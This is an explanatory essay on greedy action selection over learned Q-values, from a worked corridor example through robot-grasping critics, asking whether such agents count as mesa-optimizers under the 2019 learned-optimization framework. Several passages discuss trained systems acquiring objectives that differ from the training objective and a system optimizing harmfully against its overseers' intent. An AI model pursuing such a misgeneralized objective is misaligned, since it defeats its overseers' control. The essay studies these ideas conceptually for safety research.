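# Greedy Action Selection over Learned Value Functions as a Minimal Form of Optimization

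## Value functions, greedy choice and what counts as an optimizer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its environment returns after each action. Some agents plan by working out where a course of action would lead before they act. Others learn to estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and take the action with the highest estimate. The estimate is called a value function, and the rule for choosing is called greedy action selection.

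An agent that acts greedily over a learned value function does very little computation when it chooses an action. This makes it a good test case for the AI safety question of when a trained system has an objective of its own rather than just useful habits from training. Answering this question first requires some definitions and an example small enough to check by hand.

### States, rewards and values

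The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state (possibly with some randomness) and gives the agent a reward. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state.

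Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The sum of these discounted rewards is the return.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines two kinds of value function in terms of the return. The state value V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy π. The action value, or Q-value, is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s now and follows π from then on:

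$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\Big|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The action a need not be the one π would select, so Q-values give the value of a single departure from the policy. A star, as in Q\*, denotes the values under an optimal policy, one that no other policy outperforms from any state.

A reward is what the environment gives the agent on one step. A value is a prediction of the discounted total of future rewards, so a state that gives no reward can still have a high value if large rewards are a few steps away.

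The definition of Q\* involves a sum that may run forever, but an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman replaces it with something local. The Bellman optimality equation is

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Each value depends only on its immediate successors, and Q\* is the only function that satisfies the equation for every state and action.

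Given any table of Q-values, the greedy policy picks the action with the largest value in each state (the argmax), without checking whether the values are accurate. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier define this policy for any Q-function and note that it is optimal if the Q-function is Q\*.

To choose greedily, an agent that knows only V\* must also know how the environment behaves, because it has to work out which state each action leads to before it can compare actions. Q-values already include the effect of each action, so an agent that has them can compare actions without that knowledge.

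### A corridor with two exits

An agent moves left or right along a corridor of three squares, labeled A, B and C from left to right, with an exit at each end. Leaving by either exit ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving by the right exit and 0 for every other step. A green marker hangs at the right exit but gives no reward itself. The discount factor is 0.9.

The Bellman equation gives the exact table when solved backwards from the rewarded exit. Stepping right from C gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows, so Q(C, right) = 1. This is the best value available in C because the corridor gives at most one reward. Stepping right from B gives no immediate reward and leads to C, so Q(B, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is the best value available in B because stepping left only delays the reward. Stepping right from A leads to B, so Q(A, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

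The values of moves away from the payout are calculated in the same way. A step left from C leads to B, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A step left from B leads to A, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A step left from A ends the episode with no reward, so its value is 0.

| Square | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.81 | 1 |

A step in the wrong direction from B still scores 0.729 because Q\* is calculated assuming the best possible behavior after the step. An agent that moves from B into A by mistake can turn round and leave by the right exit on its fourth step instead of its second, so the mistake adds just two steps of discounting. Only the step left from A cannot be corrected afterward, and it alone has the value 0.

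A greedy agent that starts in A compares 0 for left with 0.81 for right and steps right. In B it compares 0.729 with 0.9 and steps right again. In C it compares 0.81 with 1, leaves by the right exit and collects the reward. It takes the shortest route to the reward by reading six numbers and making three comparisons.

The greedy choice depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0, the only entry above zero is Q(C, right), so an agent in A or B has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 1, every entry except Q(A, left) equals 1. Murphy points out that the values then give no guidance in the middle square, because both directions eventually lead to the goal. With γ = 0.9, later rewards count for less, so the shorter route has the higher value.

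### Learning the values from experience

The derivation above relied on a complete description of the corridor, which an agent normally lacks. Q-learning learns the same table without one. Chris Watkins introduced the method in a PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. According to Royal Holloway's account of the method's history, the algorithm can in principle learn optimal control without modelling the transition probabilities or the expected rewards.

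Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of the table:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\, y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

Here y is a new estimate of the action's value, computed from the reward just received and the table's highest value for any action b available in the next state. The difference between y and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error, and the learning rate η sets what fraction of it is added to the entry. If the episode has ended, the max term is zero because there is no next state.

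The fresh estimate is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed outcome in place of the average and the current table in place of Q\*. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from logical specifications, uses Q-learning in environments small enough to solve exactly. Its learner never receives the transition probabilities or the reward function. The exact Q\* covers every entry in the learned table, so the paper can check each learned policy against the true optimum.

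Murphy traces Q-learning through this corridor (turned vertically, so the actions are up and down), with every entry starting at zero and a learning rate of 1. In the first episode the agent wanders back and forth before it leaves C by the rewarded exit. Only Q(C, right) changes, to 1, because every earlier step gave no reward and led to a square whose entries were all zero. In the second episode the agent steps from B into C, where the best entry is now 1, and Q(B, right) becomes 0.9. In the third, Q(A, right) becomes 0.81, and a stray step back from C to B sets Q(C, left) to 0.81 as well. In the fourth, a stray step from B to A sets the last missing value, Q(B, left), to 0.729.

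So value spreads backwards from the reward one square at a time, as the algorithm updates each entry using a neighboring entry that it updated earlier. The finished table reflects a chain of three steps, although each update used information from only one step ahead and the algorithm never stored a route.

During training, the agent usually follows an "ε-greedy" rule, taking the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with small probability ε. Without the random actions, some entries would never receive any data. They do not distort the estimates, because the update assumes the best next action even when the agent takes a different one. When the values are stored in a table, they provably converge to Q\* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

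Tables are only practical for small problems. In larger ones, a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, takes the state as input and outputs the values. Lu and colleagues warn that convergence is then no longer guaranteed. The method can still work very well. Google DeepMind's version with deep networks learned to play Atari 2600 games at the level of expert humans.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent acts without a model that predicts the result of each action. The corridor table has 0.81 under "A, right" but no record that stepping right from A leads to B. A model-based agent learns such facts, and then either computes a policy from them or searches ahead when it has to act. From B, it could simulate stepping to C and then out of the right exit, where the reward is 1. Discounting that reward once would give 0.9, the same number that the greedy agent looks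 up.

Agents also differ in which part chooses the action. Many systems have an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic as supplying the temporal-difference error that the actor uses to improve its policy. Once training is over, deleting the critic would not change the system's behavior. The greedy agent has no actor. It uses argmax to pick the action its critic scores highest, so changing a single score can change what the agent does.

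### What counts as an optimizer

The corridor agent reliably takes the best route, but that is not enough to make it an optimizer under one influential definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies or something similar) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning algorithm qualifies because it searches through plans, and a learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. An image classifier generally does not qualify, even though a learning algorithm optimized it to make few errors.

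The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so good results alone do not satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which dependably keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), and Filan gives the researcher Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Filan has since summarized the outlook behind the post as the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

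When a system is trained, optimization can occur at two levels. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the trained system is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs, so a trained system that performs no optimization has no mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective. It is whatever criterion training found that produced good performance, and it may differ from the base objective.

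"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue. More formally, the behavioral objective is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, because there is always a function that equals 1 if the system does exactly what it actually does and 0 otherwise. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes such a function, but knowing this isn't useful. An optimizer is more likely to have a behavioral objective that helps predict what it will do next.

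The gap between objectives shows up when the environment changes. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, go just as competently to a red object, or fail to do anything sensible. The green marker in the corridor is like the red color of the doors: as long as it hangs at the rewarded exit, "collect the reward" and "reach the green marker" predict exactly the same steps. A neural network that receives a picture of the corridor can register the marker, while a table indexed by A, B and C cannot.

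An observer who watched the corridor agent would probably infer a behavioral objective like "leave by the right exit, quickly". Whether the agent also has a mesa-objective depends on whether it is an optimizer in the 2019 sense, which is disputed. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They assume that a system with internal search has enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives from it, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

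The greedy agent falls between their examples. In square B, it and the planning agent both step right. The planner calculates its 0.9 by simulating the move through C and out of the exit. The greedy agent reads the values 0.9 and 0.729 and takes the move with the larger one. Unlike a bottle cap, it compares its options by an explicit score. But it never works out what follows from either option, and it would compare them the same way if the two numbers were random.

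## How an agent finds its highest-valued action

In the corridor, taking the argmax means comparing two numbers. DQN (deep Q-network), the Google DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, compares at most 18, one for each joystick action. Its network takes recent screen images as input and outputs a value for every action in a single pass. The program then picks the action with the highest value, and this maximum is exact because every action is scored.

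This only works when there are few enough actions for each to have its own output. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in Complex Action Spaces without Policy Gradients*, point out that exact maximization takes too much computation in large or continuous action spaces, which has traditionally confined Q-learning to small, finite ones. For example, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained robots to grasp objects. Each action specifies how far to move the gripper in three dimensions, how far to rotate it, and whether to open it, close it or end the attempt. Dividing the three distances and the angle into 20 levels each would give 160,000 combinations, before counting the gripper commands.

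For actions like these, the network instead needs to take the action as an input alongside the camera image and output only that action's value. The critic can then score any movement, but the agent needs a way to choose which movements to score.

### Sampling and refining candidates

QT-Opt has no actor. It uses the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds:

1. Draw 64 random actions and score each one with the critic.
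2. Keep the six with the highest scores and fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) to them.
3. Draw 64 new actions from that Gaussian and score them too.

QT-Opt stops after these two rounds, so it scores 128 actions for every movement the robot makes. Training uses the same procedure, because the Q-learning update also needs the highest value available in the next state.

Sampling suits this problem because the critic's scores can have several peaks. Kalashnikov and colleagues note that reaching toward either of two objects may have a high value, while reaching into the gap between them has a low one. If the six best actions include some toward each object, the fitted Gaussian will be centered on the gap. But it will be wide, so the second batch should still contain actions toward both objects. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the method as only "moderately robust" to local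 optima, and only when actions have few dimensions.

The critic learned from over 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robots, and the system picked up 96% of objects it had not seen in training. No other learned component proposes movements when the robot acts. These facts don't settle whether two rounds of sampling count as a search under the 2019 definition.

### Ranking the proposals of an imitation policy

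More recent robotics systems often start from a policy that already moves sensibly. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and they usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Given the same image and instruction, such a model can produce many different movements, some better than others. Several research groups therefore keep the model's parameters fixed and train a separate critic to score its movements. The robot samples a few movements from the model and executes the one with the highest score.

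The agent takes the argmax over only the proposals. If the N proposals are drawn independently, the highest-scoring one will on average outscore a fraction N/(N+1) of the movements the model could have produced, which is two-thirds for two draws and 98% for 50. Drawing more proposals gives the critic more influence over the choice, but also makes the agent more likely to select a movement whose value the critic overestimates.

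In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) ranked 50 proposed actions at every step on a real robot arm. The average success rate across six tasks rose from 24% to 44%. In a separate timing test, ranking 50 proposed actions made each step take 1.59 times as long.

Later systems mostly score action chunks, which are short sequences of movements that the robot carries out before choosing again. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) train a critic that takes the current state and a whole chunk as input and outputs the chunk's value. Unlike a planner, the critic does not simulate the chunk.

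*Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws five candidate chunks of 30 movements four times a second, and a critic chooses among them. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, the system succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% when it drew only one candidate and 84.9% when it picked one of the five at random. The five candidates contain different amounts of leftover noise, which a second network cleans up after the choice, so a random pick can be a bad one. The single-candidate comparison is therefore the fairer measure of what the critic adds.

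In November 2026, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues reported gains from choosing between just two candidate actions in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their critic has around half a million parameters and learned from 100 attempts per task, with only the final success or failure as feedback. Success on three real-robot tasks rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. On four LIBERO tasks it rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, but with 600 episodes per method that is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could account for it. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 to choose between the candidates gave no higher success rate, and each decision took over seven seconds instead of 0.7.

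Their critic estimates

$$Q^{\pi}(x,U) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid x,\, U;\ \pi \text{ thereafter})$$

where x is what the robot has observed, U is the chunk and π is the imitation policy. This is an action value with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. It is the value of departing from π once, as in the definition of Q-values, so the critic is estimating Q<sub>π</sub> rather than Q\*. In practice the robot departs from π again at the next decision, when the critic makes another choice.

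Nakamoto and colleagues tested how much each part contributes in a simulated task of putting an eggplant in a basket. The imitation policy alone succeeded 49% of the time, as did choosing among its proposals at random. Using the critic to choose raised the success rate to 84%. When the critic ranked random movements instead of the policy's proposals, the robot never succeeded. The critic could identify better proposals, but it needed the imitation policy to supply competent movements. QT-Opt works without an imitation policy, perhaps because its critic learned from a huge number of the robots' own attempts.

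Some systems that look similar do not use a value function. *RoboMonkey* (2025) also samples candidate actions and executes the one that a learned verifier rates best. However, the verifier learns from pairs of actions in which the preferred action is closer to the demonstrator's, so its score measures resemblance to a demonstration rather than expected future reward.

A critic can also shape an action without ranking anything. In *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the robot's model starts from random noise and generates a chunk of 50 movements, or 400 numbers in total, in ten steps. At every step, the system computes the critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the chunk would raise its score fastest, and nudges the chunk that way. Success across six real-robot tasks rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On three of those tasks, the critic's nudges raised success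 by 25 percentage points, while nudges of the same size in random directions lowered it by 13.3 points. The changes were only about 3% to 5% of the typical distance between two of the model's own samples.

### Actors trained on a critic

The agents above do some maximizing every time they act. An actor does most of this work in advance. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a second network μ takes the state as input and outputs a single action. Training changes the network's parameters θ to raise the critic's score for that action, using the chain rule:

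$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s,\mu_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)$$

The first factor on the right gives the direction in which the action should change to score higher. The second gives the parameter changes that move the action in that direction.

For example, suppose an action is a single number a, the critic's score in some state is 1 − (a − 0.3)², and the actor currently outputs 0.1. The slope of the score at 0.1 is 0.4, which is positive, so training pushes the output up. The slope reaches zero at 0.3, which is the argmax. If the score had several peaks, the actor could settle on a lower one.

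Once training has repeated this over many states, one pass through the actor gives an action that should score well, without the agent having to score any actions. This is amortized optimization, in which training does the computationally intensive optimization and stores the result in a function that takes little compute to evaluate. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) takes the exact argmax when actions are discrete and typically uses a learned actor as a "computational proxy for the maximizer" when they are continuous. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) trains its actor the same way but has two critics, and uses the lower of their estimates in its training targets to counter overestimation.

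The proxy can fail even when the critic is useful. Nakamoto and colleagues also tested actors from the two methods they used to train critics. Both actors failed every trial on two simulated tasks, including the eggplant task, because they kept the gripper open. The researchers attribute this to the actors' simple Gaussian outputs, which are a poor fit for gripper commands that are nearly always fully open or fully closed. Ranking proposals avoided this problem because the imitation policy could already produce both commands.

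*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D’Oro and colleagues, 2025) uses a TD3-style actor even on Atari, where the actions are discrete. The actor outputs one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. Unlike DQN's, these numbers are not estimates of future reward, so an argmax in an agent's code does not show that the agent compares values.

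Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, describe a design between an actor and a fresh optimization for each action. An ordinary actor produces its answer in one pass, and they show that this answer can be much worse than the best available, a shortfall called the amortization gap. Their network instead takes its current answer and the gradient of an objective based on the critic's score, and outputs an improved answer. It does this five times per action, so the agent needs the critic when it runs.

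In one test, a network trained with one critic quickly found actions close to the best under a different critic. It had apparently learned something general about how to improve an action's score, beyond which actions the first critic scored highest. The method outperformed ordinary actors on standard simulated control tasks, but it also caused values to be overestimated more unless the researchers corrected for this.

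### Agents that run without a critic

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used policy gradient method, which means that it directly adjusts the probabilities that an actor gives to actions. As Tavakoli and colleagues explain, these methods use value estimates to train the actor but do not need them to select actions. PPO's critic usually estimates the state value V(s). In the simplest version, when the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the learner computes the temporal-difference error from state values:

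$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Training makes the action more likely if the step turned out better than the critic predicted (a positive error), and less likely if it turned out worse.

In the corridor, an untrained actor that moves left or right at random has state values of about 0.17 in A, 0.38 in B and 0.67 in C. A step right from B gives 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.38, or about 0.23, and a step left gives about −0.23, so training makes the step right more likely. After enough such updates, the actor steps right nearly every time. The critic is then no longer needed, so developers can discard it.

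Keeping the critic would not make the agent greedy over values either, because a model-free agent cannot compare actions using state values alone.

An actor's probabilities can reflect action values even though nothing in the agent outputs those values. For small, finite action spaces, Tavakoli and colleagues cite a 2017 result by O'Donoghue and others that directly connects the action preferences that a regularized form of policy gradient training converges to with the action values that Q-learning-type methods learn.

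Language models trained by reinforcement learning generally run without a critic too. Fujimoto and colleagues list them among the settings where PPO has proved effective, and PPO does not use its critic to generate text. Group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no critic even in training. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A typical open-weight model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities, but the scores are not trained as estimates of future reward.

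A developer can still add an external critic. Nakamoto and colleagues note that re-ranking a language model's outputs with a value or reward function is very effective at improving its reasoning. Companies with closed models don't publish enough about how they run them for us to rule out that they do this.

The table shows what each design does when it chooses an action after training.

| Design | Critic present at run time? | Candidates scored per choice | Choice refined in steps? |
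|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Yes | Every action, up to 18 | No |
| QT-Opt | Yes | 128, in two batches of 64 | Yes, two rounds |
| Ranking proposals, Nakamoto and colleagues | Yes | 50 on the real robot | No |
| Ranking proposals, Song and colleagues | Yes | 5 | Not by the critic; a second network cleans up the chosen chunk |
| Ranking proposals, Hsieh and colleagues | Yes | 2 | No |
| Gradient guidance, Yang and colleagues | Yes | None compared | Yes, ten steps |
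| Iterative amortization, Marino and colleagues | Yes | None compared | Yes, five steps |
| DDPG and TD3 | Not needed | None | No |
| PPO | Not needed | None | No |
| Typical open-weight language model | No | None | No |

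## Whether scoring actions and taking the best one is a search

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer must search through a space of candidates and explicitly represent its objective. A mesa-optimizer must also have acquired its optimization through training.

DQN selects from at most 18 joystick actions. These actions are outputs, so they count as candidates under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which sets no minimum number of candidates.

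DQN also has explicit scores, and a greedy choice depends only on them. The choice step alone isn't enough to determine whether a prediction of future reward amounts to an objective, because that depends on what the value function encodes.

It is harder to say whether DQN searches. Once the network has produced the values, a few lines of ordinary code go through them and keep the largest, which covers the whole space. But the code doesn't generate candidates, use one score to choose where to look next, or predict what an action would lead to. The definition leaves open whether a search must do any of these things.

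DQN most clearly fails to meet the requirement that training produce the optimization. Engineers write the argmax by hand, and training only adjusts the network that computes the scores.

### An exchange about DQN

DQN came up as an edge case in online comments on the 2019 paper. Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the distinction between mesa-objective and behavioral objective mattered much. He wrote that a fully trained DQN agent behaves as if it optimizes the game score, even though it does no search at any time step. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it can be right to treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behavior well. A tree behaves as if it maximizes the sunlight on its leaves, and this description is useful whether or not anything inside the tree compares options.

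Everitt also questioned whether agents with an internal objective behave any more predictably in new situations. A DQN agent will keep pursuing reward as long as its Q-function generalizes. A planner may have a clear objective and still behave unpredictably, because its learned model of the environment may only be accurate in situations like those it was trained on.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, replied that any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere. If we know that a system makes decisions by evaluating X internally, we at least know to expect failures where the evaluation doesn't connect to the rest of the system as it should. We have less idea when to stop trusting the description if we only know that the system looks as if it optimizes X.

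Mikulik was also unsure that DQN belonged among the non-optimizers, because it performs "rudimentary optimisation" by taking an argmax of the Q-function. Mikulik argued that if learning goes well, the Q-function literally represents the agent's objective, since training selects it for predicting return accurately rather than for obtaining a high return. Agents trained by policy optimization methods such as PPO are only supposed to score well on an objective, not to represent it. Everitt conceded that PPO might have been a better example.

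This is weaker support for calling DQN an optimizer than it may seem. Mikulik professed in a postscript to be "quite confused about DQN's status", and claimed only that we might plausibly want to call DQN an optimizer without calling PPO one. That claim is well founded, because a trained DQN agent needs its value estimates to act and a trained PPO agent does not. Mikulik also suggested an experiment comparing how coherent the preferences revealed by DQN and PPO agents are.

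Turner made a similar distinction in a later essay about trained policies. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that such policies do not, in general, end up optimizing reward. According to a note added in 2023, the essay addresses policy gradient methods such as PPO, so its argument doesn't automatically apply to an agent that chooses by comparing values.

### What the 2019 paper implies

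The paper never directly says whether DQN's argmax is a search, but several passages suggest that the paper does not treat it as one.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a neural network optimizer. TreeQN is a Q-learning agent that performs a tree search as part of computing its values. They call it an optimizer "by design", and add that a DQN agent with a sufficiently expressive value network might learn a similar algorithm. They look for the optimizer inside the network that computes the values. If taking the argmax over those values were enough, ordinary DQN would already be an optimizer by design, and they could have used it as the example.

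They treat chess the same way. They write that if one could train a straightforward DQN agent to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, "producing a mesa-optimizer". So they apparently don't think the agent's argmax over legal moves is enough to make it a mesa-optimizer.

They also write that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input independently, will never be a mesa-optimizer. The corridor agent's value table seems to fit this description. However, the table outputs values, which the argmax then uses to choose an action, so the remark may rule out optimization only inside the table.

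In a later exchange, Mikulik asked Hubinger whether "mesa-optimizer" meant an algorithm that literally searches or something looser. Hubinger meant "something mechanistically implementing search", and probably would not count a "bag of heuristics" unless the heuristics guided something like a planning process. A Q-function could be described as a large collection of heuristics about which actions lead to high reward, and greedy selection uses them without planning. On this reading, DQN would probably not qualify, though Hubinger noted that the answer depends on what exactly "bag of heuristics" means.

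### Selection and control

Abram Demski thought the word "optimizer" covered two different things, selection processes and control processes. He separates them in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which he wrote in response to the paper.

A selection process can test any candidate to see how good it is. Testing one candidate does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A typical example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly modifies a candidate solution and checks the result. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and each adjustment affects which ones it can make later.

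Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others. A filter is a weak optimizer because it makes only one pass. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering. In Demski's account, whether a system can select also depends on the resources needed to evaluate candidates. If evaluation takes so many resources that the system can't test anything in advance, it has to commit to one option and can only be a controller. If evaluation takes very few, the system can check every option and output the best one.

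DQN's argmax is that second limiting case. It can score all 18 actions before taking any of them, and scoring one does not affect the others. By Demski's criteria this is selection, even though the agent makes only one pass and sees an estimate of each action's value instead of its actual result. Demski does not require perfect feedback, and places game-tree search firmly on the selection side even though it also relies on approximate evaluations.

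Over a whole game, the same agent is a controller, because it plays one sequence of actions and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Demski describes chess programs as control processes that use selection internally, and considers this the best known way to build powerful controllers. A greedy agent also uses selection inside a control process, but its selection step is much smaller.

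The distinction also gives two ways to measure how well the agent does. As a selector, it should find the option with the highest score, which a DQN agent does perfectly every time. As a controller, it should achieve good results in the environment, which depends on whether the scores are right. If someone filled the corridor table with random numbers, the agent would still select the larger number every time, but it might walk out of the wrong exit or pace between two squares forever. Demski compares confusing selection with control to confusing a map with the territory.

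Demski's classification therefore supports Mikulik's suggestion that the argmax is a rudimentary form of optimization. But we learn little from this, because under the same classification a perfect selector can still achieve nothing.

Demski did not treat selection as the only kind of optimization worth worrying about. Plants, for example, are controllers with no apparent explicit target, yet they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. A system like that could optimize powerfully and harmfully for something without any internal search, though it would not explicitly plan to turn on its overseers.

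### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimizer by when the optimization happens. A direct optimizer computes its answer to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer instead applies a function it learned in advance, as DDPG's actor does.

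Millidge classifies model-free reinforcement learning, including Q-learning and policy gradients, as amortized optimization. These methods use reward only to update a Q-function or policy during training. Many systems combine the two kinds of optimization. AlphaGo, for instance, is a planner at its core, but it uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value function to judge positions without playing them out.

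A 2023 summary of the essay, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, goes further. It describes amortized optimizers, "naively", as systems that evaluate a fixed learned function and do not directly compute an argmax of any particular objective when they run. This is false of DQN's choice step, in which the network evaluates a learned function and the program then computes an argmax over the results.

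The claim can be defended by reading "objective" narrowly. A direct optimizer in Millidge's sense maximizes a specific loss or reward function, whereas DQN takes the argmax of a learned value estimate. But then the two kinds of system differ in what they maximize rather than in whether they take an argmax.

A greedy agent amortizes one part of the problem and solves the other directly. Choosing well in square B of the corridor requires working out what each direction leads to, then comparing the two. Training works out where the directions lead and stores the results as 0.9 and 0.729, and the agent compares these values when it acts. PPO amortizes the comparison as well, because its actor outputs the preferred action without consulting any values. A planner does both parts when it acts, often with some help from learned estimates.

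Millidge proposes imagining unlimited computing power, which shows how much DQN relies on stored computation. A direct optimizer with unlimited compute finds the best solution. A DQN agent with unlimited compute at run time would act exactly as before, because it already scores every action and takes the exact maximum. QT-Opt, the robot grasping system that samples 128 movements per choice, could use extra compute to find movements that its critic scores higher, but not to detect errors in the critic. In both agents, the quality of the stored values limits how good the choice can be.

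### The objection from classifiers

If taking the highest of several explicit scores is a search, then many systems that people don't usually think of as optimizers perform one. An image classifier typically computes a score for each label and reports the highest-scoring one. A commenter on the 2023 summary pointed out that a language model set to temperature 0 does the same with possible next tokens, and asked how direct and amortized optimizers differ. Yet Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as an example of systems that generally do not optimize.

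One possible reply is that classifier scores and Q-values mean different things. A classifier's score for "cat" estimates how likely the image is to show a cat, and choosing the most probable label only reports that estimate, without changing what the image shows. A Q-value estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes a given action, so choosing the action with the highest Q-value is a choice among consequences.

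This reply is reasonable, but it does not identify any difference in the choice step. Suppose an agent sees an image, chooses one of the possible labels, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, after which the episode ends. The value of each action is then the probability that the label is correct, which is what a classifier estimates. A Q-learning agent and a classifier could end up with the same network, the same scores and the same argmax. According to the 2019 paper, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so it would be odd to count one as an optimizer and not the other.

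DQN differs from a classifier because its scores usually depend on what happens many steps later. The 0.9 for stepping right from B reflects a reward that the agent will only receive after another step. This dependence is a property of the value function, so it would be a reason to look for an optimizer there or in the training that built it, not in the argmax.

We could instead accept the conclusion and call a classifier a very weak optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that classifiers are not optimizers "in general", which does not entirely rule this out. But if almost every neural network with a list of scored outputs is an optimizer, knowing that a system is an optimizer does not help us predict whether it will behave dangerously or pursue anything at all.

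A third response is to define search more strictly. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) examined algorithms that clearly search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, along with disputed cases such as natural selection, and found that they tend to generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the set of possible solutions. DQN only evaluates, since its candidates come from a fixed list and it doesn't refine them. A robot that ranks proposals from an imitation policy both generates and evaluates candidates. QT-Opt does all three. It samples a batch of movements, scores them, and uses the six best to decide where to sample the second batch.

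By this standard, DQN and the classifier both fail and QT-Opt passes, which seems about right. But the standard gives an awkward result if QT-Opt controls a robot with only 18 possible movements. Engineers could replace its two rounds of sampling with an exact comparison of all 18, and its critic would score the robot's choices at least as high. The system would then no longer count as an optimizer, even though it had become better at maximizing. NicholasKees and janus don't offer their description as a definition, and they note that people often search in quite different ways, for instance by looking for constraints that any solution has to satisfy.

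They suggest another sign of general-purpose search, which is that it can be retargeted. The pathfinding algorithm A\* takes a destination as one of its inputs, so a user can change the destination and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. DQN's argmax looks retargetable in this sense, because the same code will maximize any scores that it receives. But new scores are much harder to supply than a new destination. If the corridor's reward moved to the left exit, a planner would need to know only where the reward now was. The greedy agent would need new values for four of its six table entries:

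| Square | Left, reward at right exit | Left, reward at left exit | Right, reward at right exit | Right, reward at left exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

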